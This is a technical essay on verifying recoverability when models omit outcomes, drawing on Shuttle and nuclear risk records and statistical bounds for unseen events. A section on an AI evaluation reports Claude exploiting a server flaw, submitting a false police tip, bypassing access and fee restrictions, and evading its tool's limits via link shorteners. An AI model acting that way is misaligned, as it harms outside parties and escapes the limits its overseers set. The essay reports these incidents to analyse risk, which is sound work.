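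Pflueger and Everett compared these decisions with the correct ones in 300,000 simulated runs of up to ten steps, in which a robot moved at random among 15 obstacles. The program never passed an unsafe state as safe, but it did reject safe states. It did so 264,064 times when the return had to end within 0.075 of the previous state, and 27,974 times when the tolerance was 0.15. Pflueger and Everett warn that a looser tolerance also makes the program more likely to pass an unsafe state. Since it passed none in these runs, we can put an upper bound on the rate of such errors, but the bound depends on how many of the proposed states were unsafe, not on the number of runs.

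The experiments also used the test to protect agents during training. In one task, an agent balances a pole on a cart and earns more reward for letting the pole lean.

| Method | Training runs that broke the limit | Final reward |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 77.3% | 542 |
| Leave No Trace, which also learns a policy for going back | 58.5% | 120 |
| Reversibility learned from experience | 35.1% | 539 |
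| Search for a way back in the simulator | 0% | 534 |
| Perfect knowledge of what is unsafe | 0% | 538 |

Searching for a way back did about as well as perfect knowledge. The two methods that had to learn about reversal made many mistakes, especially early in training, when they had little experience. But the search planned in a simulator that had no randomness and exactly matched the world in which the agent acted, an advantage it would not have with a physical cart. The assumption about unsafe states also held automatically, because a run ended as soon as the pole leaned too far.

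*Learning to Undo* (2025) depends even more on the simulator. It combines an estimate of whether the agent can reverse an action with a rollback that restores the system's earlier state, and it reports over 99% fewer catastrophic failures and illegal actions in two test environments. Tests that removed one component at a time showed that the rollback produced most of the improvement. Restoring an earlier state is easy in a program, but verification has to establish whether anyone can do it on a real system.

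*REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) uses information from the simulator more carefully, to grade the agents rather than to help them. Across five physics simulators, it provides an adjustable setting for how reversible an environment is and a procedure for establishing whether a state is truly recoverable. As irreversibility increased, agents that were never reset ended up permanently trapped, while agents that were reset after each episode kept learning. Reversible environments with the same geometry did not cause this collapse, so task difficulty alone does not explain it. A safety filter could recognise danger accurately from camera images, but it prevented failure only where the robot had some way to avoid the trap, and elsewhere it could only call for human help.

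A monitor can also predict recoverability directly. *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* (2026) trains one for a walking robot and scores it by recall, the share of truly recoverable states it identifies, and precision, the share of states it calls recoverable that really are. Precision matters more for safety, because low precision means that many of the states the monitor calls recoverable are not. Computing either score requires knowing whether each state is truly recoverable. The researchers later used the monitor on a physical robot, where confirming that a state is unrecoverable may mean letting the robot fall.

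### Outcomes missing from the simulation

A simulation can refute a supposed guarantee and measure how conservative a valid one is. It cannot test whether the list of outcomes is complete, because the true model comes from the same class as the models under test. Akshay and colleagues changed the probabilities but kept the states, and Yang and colleagues gave every algorithm the set of states. If an analyst ran Pflueger and Everett's program on a simulator of the disturbed system that omitted the transition to L, the program would find a way back from D every time and classify D as safe. Adding more runs would not change that result.

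The Martian experiments go a little further because they used real heights from Mars. But the researchers still chose the rules of movement themselves, and the two teams chose different ones. Moldovan and Abbeel let their rover climb slopes of up to 5 degrees, the most it could manage without slipping. Turchetta and colleagues, who cite the same 2007 engineering guide, put the maximum at 30 degrees and had their explorer stay below 25. A rover in a crater with 20-degree walls could therefore climb out in one simulation but not in the other. Each explorer performed well under its own rule, but neither experiment could show which rule was right. In both simulations, whether a move succeeded depended only on height, so a rover could not sink into soft sand on a gentle slope.

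Researchers could usefully test how a verification method handles an omission by including a lost state in the simulated world but leaving it out of the model the method uses. For example, they could check whether a run-time monitor raises the alarm before or after the loss. But the researchers would choose how often the loss occurs, so the test wouldn't show how often real models omit something important.

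Experiments on the actual system do not have this limitation. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) classifies the actions of AI agents that use software tools by whether someone can restore the earlier state exactly, compensate for the change, recover only with difficulty, or not recover at all. The classifier followed its declared rules on the test suite. Controlled experiments then confirmed several of the reasons behind the rules. They also revealed two things that checking the classifier against its own rules could not have revealed: an exception involving an unfinished merge in Git, a program that tracks versions of files, and the fact that restoration in a web browser depended on the browser.

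## Records of real systems: how often models left out the outcome that mattered

For a few real systems, engineers published a failure probability before the accidents happened. Comparing these predictions with the accident records gives some idea of how large unmodeled probability can be. A prediction can be too low because the model underestimates the probability of one route to an accident or omits the route entirely.

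Most of these predictions come from probabilistic risk assessments. Analysts list sequences of events that end in an accident (a lost state), estimate the probability of each sequence, and add up the probabilities.

### The Space Shuttle

NASA flew the Shuttle 135 times and lost two crews, on Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. That is about one loss in 68 flights. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) collects earlier predictions of this rate. The last column of the table below gives the chance of at least two losses in 135 flights if the prediction had been right for every flight.

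| Early prediction | Chance of losing the crew on one flight | Chance of at least two losses |
|---|---|---|
| Wiggins analysis, low end | 1 in 10,000 | 0.00009 |
| Wiggins analysis, high end | 1 in 1,000 | 0.008 |
| Limited risk assessment of 1985 | 1 in 131 | 0.28 |
| Weatherwax analysis | 1 in 35 | 0.90 |

The Wiggins figures were almost certainly too low. The other two fit the record, but the record is an average over flights of a vehicle that NASA kept changing. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used 30 years of flight experience and NASA's latest Shuttle risk model to reconstruct the risk at key flights. It put the risk for the first flight at 1 in 12. The risk hardly improved over the first 25 flights, and it fell substantially only after events such as the two accidents had made its main causes obvious. Sometimes it rose. For example, the total risk went up by about 80% when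 NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the external fuel tank, because more debris then hit the orbiter.

The 24 successful flights before Challenger could not have ruled out a risk this high. The formula for a count of zero gives a 95% upper confidence bound of 0.117, or about 1 in 8.5, on the loss probability. If the risk was 1 in 12, the chance of 24 straight successes was 12%. The reconstruction is also a model, built with hindsight, and it may overstate the risk. It implies about two losses in the first 25 flights, and there was one. But at 1 in 12, the chance of at most one loss is 37%, so the record doesn't really conflict with the reconstruction.

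Benjamin and colleagues then asked how much of the risk an assessment could have found before the accidents. In the reconstruction for the first flight, they replaced the probabilities of debris strikes and solid rocket motor failure with much smaller, present-day values. The total risk fell from 1 in 12 to 1 in 42, so these two causes account for about 70% of the first flight's risk. But 1 in 42 is still 24 times the high end of the Wiggins range, so that prediction would have been far too low even without these two causes. Just before the Challenger flight, the actual risk was about five times what a detailed assessment would have given at the time.

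This factor of five combines the two kinds of error, because Benjamin and colleagues put unknown and underappreciated risks into one category. They describe both Shuttle accidents as cases of underappreciated risk. On Challenger, hot gas leaked past a seal in a booster and struck the fuel tank. On Columbia, foam from the tank punctured the wing. Each accident involved an interaction between parts that engineers usually test separately. The Shuttle is therefore better evidence of badly underestimated risks than of risks nobody had imagined.

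### Reactor accidents and how to count them

For a nuclear reactor, the comparable event is core damage, meaning fuel damage severe enough to endanger the public if radioactive material escapes. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the first full risk assessment of nuclear plants, predicted that a US reactor would have a core melt, the more severe form of core damage, about once in 20,000 years of operation. Benjamin and colleagues count three core melts worldwide, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in about 15,000 reactor-years, or one per 5,000 reactor-years, which is four times the predicted rate.

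Other researchers got different rates from much the same history. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), a report by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), reviewed estimates published after Fukushima. The table compares the counts behind several of those estimates with the count of three.

| Events counted | Reactor-years | Average years per event |
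|---|---|---|
| 11, including early and lesser-known accidents | 14,400 | 1,300 |
| 6, with the three damaged Fukushima reactors counted separately | 15,400 | 2,600 |
| 4, only Chernobyl and the three at Fukushima | 14,500 | 3,600 |
| 3, with Fukushima counted once | 15,000 | 5,000 |
| 3 at Fukushima, among boiling water reactors with similar containments | 1,900 | 630 |

Recent risk assessments of 61 US reactors estimate one core damage accident in 10,000 to 250,000 reactor-years. The mean is about one in 20,000, the same as the 1975 prediction. Critics think these frequencies are far too low. In *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, Raju (2014) used Bayesian methods to compare the industry's predictions with the accident record and concluded that the record rules out the predictions at a very high confidence level.

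The strength of this conclusion depends on the prediction being tested. If every reactor had an accident rate of one in 20,000 years, the chance of three or more accidents in 15,000 reactor-years would be about 4%, which is suspicious but hardly conclusive. At one in 100,000 years, the chance would be about 1 in 2,000.

Siu and colleagues object to the whole comparison because dividing accidents by reactor-years treats all reactors as *exchangeable*, meaning that they have the same design, run under the same conditions and never change. But within the United States alone, assessments of different plants differ by more than a factor of ten, and operators made many improvements after Three Mile Island. Pooling the reactors repeats the problem of merged states. Using only US experience, with one accident in about 3,840 reactor-years, the report puts the rate between one accident in 100,000 reactor-years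 and one in 1,250, a range that includes the assessments' average.

The NRC began this project to answer its critics, so it was not neutral, but the objection correctly explains why a world average is a poor estimate for a particular plant. It doesn't show that the plant's own assessment is complete, and even the report says that a large gap between the two estimates should prompt analysts to re-examine their models. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, take a position in between. They regard risk assessment as weak at estimating the absolute overall risk and would supplement it with statistics from experience.

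### What the reactor models left out

Risk analyses had left out the causes of two of the three accidents. At Three Mile Island, poor control-room instruments kept operators from understanding what was happening. The Reactor Safety Study had considered a failure to get emergency cooling water to the core, but its probability for that failure did not include this cause. At Chernobyl, operators took actions that made things worse, a type of error that risk analyses at the time did not cover. Benjamin and colleagues classify only Fukushima as a known risk. By their count, known risks caused one core melt in 15,000 reactor-years, close to the predicted one in 20,000. They attribute the rest of the gap between the predicted and actual rates to omissions.

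The close match is weak evidence for the prediction, because a single event is compatible with any rate from one in 590,000 to one in 2,700. Counting Fukushima as a known risk also makes the prediction look better than it may have been. An earthquake and tsunami caused that accident, and Siu and colleagues note that the 1975 study gave no numbers for external events such as earthquakes. Engineers knew that earthquakes happen, but the figure of one in 20,000 did not include them. If Fukushima is therefore counted as an omitted risk, the prediction left out the causes of all three accidents.

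Three Mile Island also shows that the same error can count as either kind, depending on the model's level of detail. If the model has a single transition for "no cooling water", the error was too low a probability, but if it separates the causes, the error was a missing transition.

Estimates for the events that models did list were more accurate. Siu and colleagues report that the failure rates of individual components in risk assessments generally agreed with operating experience. Calculated reliabilities also agreed reasonably well with experience for four of five types of safety system, and the fifth had too little data for a proper comparison. Early experts had even overestimated how often the disturbances that start an accident would occur. Some agreement is expected because analysts derive component failure rates from operating experience, but these results still suggest that the list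 of events is the weaker part of the models.

Analysts have expanded the accident scenarios they model both after accidents and before them. The Reactor Safety Study included only a cursory analysis of the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant, and detailed fire models followed within a few years. Analysts corrected another omission without waiting for an accident. A French study found that the risk of core damage while a reactor is shut down or running at low power could be comparable to the risk at full power, and the NRC then commissioned studies of two US plants in those conditions.

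### Completeness uncertainty

Nuclear regulators use the term *completeness uncertainty* for uncertainty that comes from contributors to risk missing from the model. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes it from two other kinds of uncertainty due to lack of knowledge. Parameter uncertainty concerns the numbers in the model, such as *r* and *l*. Model uncertainty arises when there are several reasonable ways to represent something and no agreement on which is right.

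Some of these omissions are deliberate. A plant may have no earthquake model, or analysts may leave out a contributor because they think it is negligible or because they have no agreed method for modelling it, as with ageing equipment and the way an organisation is run. Other omissions are unknown because nobody has recognised that the failure can happen.

When analysts know that a model omits something that matters to the decision, the NRC's guidance lets them either add the missing part or use a conservative or bounding analysis to show that it contributes little. For example, if the modellers of D know that a loss is possible but have left it out, a bounding analysis need only show that *l* is at most 0.0053, given *r* = 0.1 and a threshold of 0.95.

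This doesn't work for an unknown omission, since an analyst cannot bound a failure that nobody has thought of unless the data happen to cover "anything else" as one outcome. The guidance relies instead on safety margins and other safeguards, along with monitoring and corrective action, none of which adds the unknown part to the calculated result. Siu and colleagues say that published uncertainty ranges typically cover only the parameters, and that analysts typically don't quantify "unknown unknowns". Readers can therefore mistake the uncertainty in one model's parameters for the full uncertainty about the plant. Monitoring is also more useful to a regulator than to the owner of a single system, because the NRC can use an accident at one reactor to improve the others, while the owner may learn of the omission only by losing the system.

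### An AI evaluation that reached real websites

AI developers also run systems in settings where they may not have listed every outcome. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of action by Claude, the company's AI model:

- using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
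- getting around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to avoid the limits of its tool for fetching web pages

Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says that the cases found so far had minimal real-world impact.

According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On July 18 it filled in a form on a police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. The police learned of this only when Anthropic told them on October 7, more than 11 weeks later. They then found that the tip had been marked as spam and had never reached them.

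A simple model of such an evaluation might have three states: the AI is working, the task has ended, and the test environment is ready for the next task. Recovery in that model is certain, because every run ends in a reset. But resetting the test environment doesn't remove a tip from a police database. To answer the question of recoverability, the model would have to list at least these outcomes:

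- The page is live, and the AI submits the form.
- The website's filter stops the tip, or investigators receive it and act on it.
- Someone at the company notices the submission, or nobody does.
- The police hear about it in time to discard the tip, or they have already spent time on it or bothered a family.

In the Philadelphia case, the filter stopped the tip long before the company reported it, so the outcome depended on a safeguard outside the evaluation.

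A barrier alone does not justify giving an outcome zero probability if the agent searches for ways past it. Someone modelling the evaluation in which Claude worked around restrictions would naturally give zero probability to reaching data behind a fee, since the fee is there to prevent it. Anthropic describes most of the behaviour as "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task.

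Anthropic has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). This is better than estimating the probability of each bad submission because it removes the transition, but it works only if the connection is really cut. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes incidents in which Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet.

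These cases show that such outcomes occur, but working out how often would require finding every case and counting the runs in which Claude could have taken the same action.

### From accident records to a rate

The factor of about four or five from the Shuttle and the reactors is weak evidence about other systems, because both estimates depend on two or three accidents. Researchers also tend to study programmes that had famous failures rather than those with cautious predictions and no accidents, so the published comparisons probably exaggerate the typical error.

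The factor also varies widely within one industry. Benjamin and colleagues compared the early failure rates of several rockets with the rates that known causes alone would have produced. They estimated the latter from the rockets' later failure rates, not from predictions made before the first launch. The ratio was about 10 for the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz family, 3 for the American Atlas and close to 1 for Delta. Delta's designers had started from Thor, an older rocket that failed in five of its first ten launches, and had replaced its unreliable components.

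For these rockets and the Shuttle, the probability of a loss typically halved after about 40 flights, because engineers removed each cause of failure once it appeared. A new kind of system has no such history, and its designers may be unable to accept the losses needed to build one. Benjamin and colleagues use the ratios to suggest safety margins, but they caution that most of their data come from spaceflight.

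Even a reliable factor would correct only models in which *l* is above zero. If the modellers of D had estimated *l* as 0.001, multiplying it by five would lower the recovery probability from 0.990 to 0.952. In the naive model *l* is zero, so multiplying it by five would leave the recovery probability unchanged.

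## How to assign probability to outcomes missing from the model

An outcome missing from the model has probability zero, and multiplying that by any factor still gives zero, so an analyst who wants to allow for the outcome has to add probability for it. The analyst must decide how much to add and how likely recovery is after that outcome.

The cautious rule is to treat every unlisted outcome as unrecoverable, with a recovery probability of 0. The true probability is at least 0, so this assumption can only lower the estimated probability of recovery. If the analyst has set aside enough probability for unlisted outcomes, the estimate is a valid lower bound whatever those outcomes turn out to be.

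### Leftover probability and outside states

Ashok and colleagues build this rule into their algorithm, which calculates a lower bound on the probability of each observed transition. These bounds add up to less than 1, and the remainder may belong to observed or unobserved transitions. The algorithm multiplies the remainder by 0 to calculate the lower bound on the probability of recovery, and by 1 to calculate the upper bound.

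For the 1,000 steps from D, Hoeffding's inequality gives lower bounds of 0.057 for returning and 0.857 for staying, which leaves a probability of 0.086 unassigned. The lower bound on recovery is 0.40, the solution of *h* = 0.057 + 0.857 · *h*. The upper bound is 1, the solution when 0.086 is added to the right side.

If the engineers know that N and D are the only possible next states, the algorithm can give the leftover probability to D, the worse of the two. The lower bound then satisfies *h* = 0.057 + 0.943 · *h*, so it is also 1. Without that knowledge, the lower bound from the same data is 0.40.

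Engineers who model drones or vehicles often cannot list every state, because positions and speeds vary continuously. *Data-Driven Yet Formal Policy Synthesis for Stochastic Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Nazeri, Badings et al., 2025) divides a bounded part of the state space into regions, makes each region a state, and adds one absorbing state for everything outside. A drone that leaves the modelled part counts as lost, even if it could fly back. The worst-case probability of reaching the goal while avoiding unsafe states in this interval model is a lower bound on that probability in the real system.

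That method needs separate samples of the noise and of the motion without noise, which are hard to get from a real drone. *Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (Nazeri, Badings and colleagues, 2025) needs only ordinary noisy observations and a Lipschitz constant, which limits how far apart two nearby starting points can end up after one step with the same noise. The analyst can therefore work out from each observation roughly where the whole surrounding region could have gone. If part of that area lies outside the modelled space, the observation counts towards the upper bound on the probability of leaving.

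The outside state covers every value of the variables in the model, but not variables that the modellers left out. If the model records only position and speed, a drone with a failing battery is still inside the modelled space, so the outside state does not cover the failure.

Giving each of many bad outcomes its own interval can also set aside too much probability. Suppose there are ten ways to get lost from D, and none occurred in 1,000 steps. If each has an interval from 0 to 0.003, their total can reach 0.03. With *r* at 0.1, the recovery probability is then 0.77. If the analyst also limits the total to 0.003, it is 0.97. *Beyond Interval MDPs* (2025) uses such limits on groups of states, because ordinary interval models include behaviour that the real system cannot produce. *DARSY* (Badings, Gracia and colleagues, 2026) implements a similar two-layer model in a software tool. The tool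 takes its samples from a simulator, so it cannot detect an outcome that the simulator omits.

### Estimating how much is missing

The simplest way to give L some probability is additive smoothing, which adds a constant to every count before dividing by the total. *Just Wing It* (Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj, 2024) traces this method to Laplace in 1814. Adding 1 to each of the three counts from D gives *l* = 1/1,003, or about 0.001. Adding 1/2, another common choice, gives about half as much.

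These numbers are estimates, not bounds. Adding 1 amounts to assuming, before seeing the data, that all combinations of the three probabilities are equally plausible. Even under this assumption, the 1,000 steps leave a 5% chance that *l* is above 0.003.

The estimate also depends on how finely the modellers divide the losses. If they list ten kinds of lost state instead of one, smoothing adds 10 to the loss count instead of 1. The total loss probability rises to about 0.01 and the recovery probability falls to 0.91, although the record is the same.

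Walley (1996), in *Inferences from Multinomial Data*, proposed the imprecise Dirichlet model, which avoids this problem. It adds *s* imaginary observations in total and lets them fall on any of the outcomes. An outcome that occurred *k* times in *n* steps then has a probability between

*k*/(*n* + *s*) and (*k* + *s*)/(*n* + *s*).

Walley suggested 1 or 2 for *s*. With *s* = 2, the total loss probability lies between 0 and 0.002, whether the model has one lost state or ten. Choosing *s* is a judgement about how cautious to be. Setting *s* = 3 gives almost the same upper limit as the 95% bound for a count of zero.

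The Good-Turing estimator needs no such constant. It estimates the missing probability as the share of observations whose outcome occurred exactly once. If we remove one observation from the record, its outcome is missing from the rest only if it occurred exactly once. The share of such observations therefore estimates how often a new observation would have an outcome missing from the record. In the earlier example of a state with 10,000 equally likely next states, about 905 of them would occur exactly once in 1,000 steps. The estimate would be 0.905, which is also the average total probability of the next states that remain unseen.

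For D, the Good-Turing estimate is 0 because both observed outcomes occurred many times. The method extrapolates from rare outcomes to rarer ones, so it suits engineers who log hundreds of different fault codes. It doesn't help when only two common outcomes have been observed and a single rare one is missing.

The estimator also assumes the observations are independent. The next states from D are independent if the Markov model is correct, but the successive states of a single run are not. Pananjady and colleagues show how badly the estimator can fail in a "sticky" system, which usually stays where it is. Suppose the system has a 0.01 probability at each step of jumping to a state chosen at random from a million. In 1,000 steps it visits about 11 states, so nearly all the probability is missing. But it spends many steps in most of the states it visits, so few occur exactly once, and the average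 estimate is at most 0.01.

One solution is to remove a window of neighbouring steps along with each observation. The window has to be much longer than the mixing time, which is roughly how many steps it takes before the system's state no longer depends on where it started. The mean squared error is about the mixing time divided by the number of steps, apart from a logarithmic factor. With a mixing time of 10 steps and a record of 1,000, the mean squared error can be around 0.01, which is a typical error of around 0.1. The method therefore cannot detect a missing probability of 0.001.

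An absorbing lost state, L, causes a further problem for these methods. They estimate the long-run share of time spent in unseen states, and the theory assumes that the record starts from the system's long-run behaviour. If *l* is positive and disturbances recur, the system eventually enters L and never leaves, so its long-run share of time in L is 1. A record that ends before the loss includes none of that time.

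### Adding evidence from outside the record

Engineers often have reasons to think a loss is unlikely, such as a design review. An ordinary Bayesian analysis could use them, but it needs a complete prior distribution for *l*, which few engineers could justify. Conservative Bayesian inference needs only one or two statements about *l*, such as "we are 90% confident that *l* is at most 0.0001". It uses the distribution that gives the most pessimistic result among all those consistent with the statements. Strigini, Zhao and colleagues have developed this approach for systems that have not yet failed, including self-driving cars in road tests.

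Suppose the engineers want to know how confident they can be that *l* is at most 0.001. The worst distribution puts the 90% at exactly 0.0001, since smaller values would explain the clean record better. It puts the other 10% just above 0.001, where the claim is false but a clean record is still fairly likely. After 1,000 steps without a loss, the confidence is

0.9 · 0.9999^1000 / (0.9 · 0.9999^1000 + 0.1 · 0.999^1000),

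or about 96%. If the engineers had started with 50% confidence instead of 90%, the result would be only 71%, so much depends on the design review.

Suppose instead that the engineers are 90% confident that *l* is exactly zero. The worst distribution puts the other 10% on values so small that they would almost never cause a loss in the record. The confidence that recovery is certain therefore stays at 90%, however long the record continues without a loss. It rises only if the engineers also know a minimum for *l* when it isn't zero. With a minimum of 0.001, the confidence reaches 96% after 1,000 steps without a loss.

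The methods give the following results for the record from D.

| Method | Loss probability per step | Recovery probability |
|---|---|---|
| Good-Turing | 0 | 1 |
| Adding 1/2 to each count | 0.0005 | 0.995 |
| Adding 1 to each count | 0.001 | 0.990 |
| Conservative Bayesian inference, starting from 90% confidence | at most 0.001, with 96% confidence | at least 0.990 |
| Imprecise Dirichlet model, *s* = 2 | at most 0.002 | at least 0.980 |
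| Bound for a count of zero, with *r* = 0.1 | at most 0.003, with 95% confidence | at least 0.971 |

A user with a threshold of 0.95 would accept the system under all of these methods, but with a threshold of 0.985 would have to choose which method to use. All the results assume that future conditions resemble those in the record.

### Sets of distributions that exclude new outcomes

An analyst can allow every distribution within some distance of the estimate instead of choosing an amount for L. The distance measure determines whether any of these distributions give an unseen outcome any probability.

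A common measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For a candidate distribution *P* and an estimate *E*, its usual form is the sum over next states of

*P* · log(*P*/*E*).

If the estimate for L is zero and *P* gives L any positive probability, the KL divergence is infinite, so a limit on it rules out every distribution in which the system can get lost. Recovery in the naive model is therefore still certain, unless the limit is loose enough to allow a zero probability of returning to N.

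Some measures of risk also ignore outcomes that the model gives zero probability. Conditional value at risk is the average over the worst outcomes, such as the worst 20%. For that 20%, Grand-Clément gives an equivalent definition as the worst average that can result from multiplying each estimated probability by up to 5 while keeping the total at 1. This can make a known loss up to five times as likely, but it leaves an estimate of zero unchanged.

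Swapping *P* and *E* in the KL formula solves the problem. If *P* gives L a probability *m* and reduces the others in proportion, the new sum is −log(1 − *m*), which is finite. A limit of 0.003 on the sum allows *m* up to 0.003. This matches the bound for a count of zero because, with 1,000 steps, both exclude any distribution under which the record is less than about 1/20 as likely as it is under the estimate.

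Total variation sets, such as the L1 balls that Suilen and colleagues describe, also allow outcomes missing from the model, because they include distributions that give L a positive probability even when its estimated probability is zero.

A total variation set can easily be too large. Meggendorfer and colleagues describe learning algorithms that calculate the set's size from the number of samples and the number of next states. For the record from D, with three next states and a 5% chance of error, the usual formula allows 0.049 of probability to move from N to L. The worst-case recovery probability is then 0.51, compared with 0.957 from Clopper-Pearson intervals.

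Wasserstein sets account for both how much probability moves and how far it moves. Suppose that L is 9 units from D and the limit is 0.009. Nature can move 0.001 from staying in D to L, which gives a recovery probability of 0.990. If L were only 1 unit away, nature could move 0.009, and the recovery probability would be 0.917. This suits physical disturbances such as wind, where a gust slightly stronger than any on record is more plausible than one ten times as strong. It is less suitable for a lost state such as a cancelled operating licence, which has no natural distance from the other states.

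### One percent at every step or one percent once

An analyst who sets aside 1% for unmodeled outcomes could mean a 1% chance of one at every step or a 1% chance that the whole model is wrong, and the two give different recovery probabilities. In the interval model of D, the worst-case probabilities were 0.08 for returning, 0.917 for staying and 0.003 for a loss, which gave a recovery probability of 0.964.

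If each step has a 1% chance of an unlisted and unrecoverable outcome, the equation becomes

*h* = 0.99 · (0.08 + 0.917 · *h*),

and *h* is 0.859. This is the same calculation as discounting with a factor of 0.99. If there is instead a 1% chance that the whole model is wrong, and recovery is impossible in that case, the result is 0.99 · 0.964, or 0.954. With a threshold of 0.95, the system fails under the first reading and passes under the second.

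The results differ so much because a disturbance lasts about 12 steps on average in the worst case, and the first reading assigns probability to missing outcomes at every step. To meet the threshold, that probability can be at most 0.12% if it is assigned at every step, or 1.4% if it is assigned only once.

For an intermediate reading, we can follow the "lightning does not strike twice" models and let nature add the 1% at no more than *k* steps. The worst case is to add it at the first *k* steps, because the disturbance may end before later ones.

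| Steps at which nature can add the charge | Recovery probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.964 |
| 1 | 0.954 |
| 2 | 0.945 |
| 5 | 0.924 |
| 10 | 0.899 |
| No limit | 0.859 |

When the agent has several actions, these models assume it knows how many times nature has already departed from the estimates. Grand-Clément notes that an agent may be unable to infer this number from the states it observes.

Assigning a probability to missing outcomes at every step suits hazards that can strike at any time, such as lightning or a careless visitor. The analyst has to adjust that probability to the length of a step. If each step in D were ten times shorter and the probability stayed at 1% per step, the recovery probability would fall from 0.859 to 0.43, even though the system had not changed. Stating the hazard as a rate per hour avoids this mistake.

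A single probability suits errors that are present from the start, such as a misunderstood repair mechanism or a bug in the verification software. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2010) discusses such errors in estimates of very unlikely catastrophes. It splits the probability of an event into two parts, one for the case where the argument behind the estimate is sound and one for the case where it is flawed. If the estimated risk is much smaller than the chance of a flaw, the part for the flawed case matters more.

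The same is true for D. With *r* at 0.1, a million steps without a loss would raise the worst-case recovery probability to 0.99997, but a 1% chance that the model is wrong lowers it to 0.990. More steps without a loss would hardly raise it, though an independent review of the model might. Assuming that recovery is impossible if the model is wrong may be too pessimistic. If the error is only that *l* is 0.02 instead of 0.003, the system still recovers with probability 0.8, and the overall probability is 0.962 instead of 0.954.

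Whether the 1% applies once or at every step matters even more when disturbances repeat. With *r* = 0.1 and *l* = 0.00003, the system survives 100 disturbances with probability 0.97. Assigning 1% to missing outcomes once, for the whole model, lowers this to 0.96, because the model is then either right for all 100 disturbances or wrong from the start. Assigning 1% at every step in D lowers it to less than 0.0001.

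Which action is better can also depend on whether the probability of a missing outcome is applied once or at every step. With no probability assigned to missing outcomes, the careful repair has a worst-case recovery probability of 0.976 and the quick repair has 0.964. Applying a 1% probability once lowers these to 0.966 and 0.954, so the careful repair is still better. But the careful repair takes about 49 steps on average in the worst case, and applying 1% at every step lowers its recovery probability to 0.65, compared with 0.859 for the quick repair. The quick repair is better once the probability exceeds about 1 in 3,000 per step.

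### Does this caution rule out every action?

If every action might have an unlisted outcome, and the analyst treats all such outcomes as unrecoverable, no action makes recovery certain. This includes doing nothing, since something unexpected can also happen to a system that waits. Users who require certainty would therefore have to reject every option.

Whether an action meets a user's threshold depends on how much probability the analyst sets aside for outcomes missing from the model. Setting aside the same amount for every action does not change which action is best, so the user can still choose the best one even if none meets the threshold.

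A deadline limits how much unlisted outcomes can reduce the probability of returning, because the bound of *k* · *d* for returning within *k* steps applies here too. If each step has a 0.0001 probability of an unlisted outcome, a deadline of 50 steps keeps the reduction to at most 0.005. But the calculation then excludes anything that happens after the deadline, so the deadline should reflect a real limit, such as how long the fuel lasts.

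Analysts can also use data to estimate the probability of outcomes missing from the model, instead of picking a round number. *Temporal Logic Control for Nonlinear Stochastic Systems Under Unknown Disturbances* (2024) uses samples to estimate the range of disturbances to expect, and bounds the probability that the system ends up somewhere those disturbances could take it. Only the remaining probability, which can be small, needs a pessimistic assumption. For example, if 1,001 gusts of wind are independent and come from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the strongest, so the chance that the last gust is stronger than the previous 1,000 is 1/1,001. Even if analysts assume that every such gust wrecks the drone, they need to assign only about 0.001 per gust to that outcome.

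The probability assigned to missing outcomes should not include a risk that the upper bound of 0.003 already covers. If the analyst defined L in advance as "anything else", they need to add probability only for risks that the record cannot show, such as a change in the environment.

A fallback action can make some unlisted outcomes recoverable. Suppose it brings the system back from a share *f* of them. With a 1% charge at every step, the equation for D becomes

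*h* = 0.99 · (0.08 + 0.917 · *h*) + 0.01 · *f*.

*f* has to be at least 0.84 to meet the threshold of 0.95. Nobody can test a fallback on outcomes that nobody has thought of, so the case for a high *f* is strongest when the fallback works regardless of the cause. Switching to a spare machine may meet this condition if the two machines share no parts, software or power supply.

Suppose an agent recognises that it is in an unfamiliar state, stops and calls an operator. If at each step help arrives with probability *q* and the system is lost with probability *w*, the chance of rescue is *q*/(*q* + *w*), the same formula as for D. With *w* = 0.01, help must arrive within about 20 steps on average to raise *f* to 0.84. This calculation assumes that the agent always notices that something is wrong and that the operator can always repair it. If the unlisted outcome is an absorbing state, the operator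 cannot rescue the system, however quickly the agent calls.
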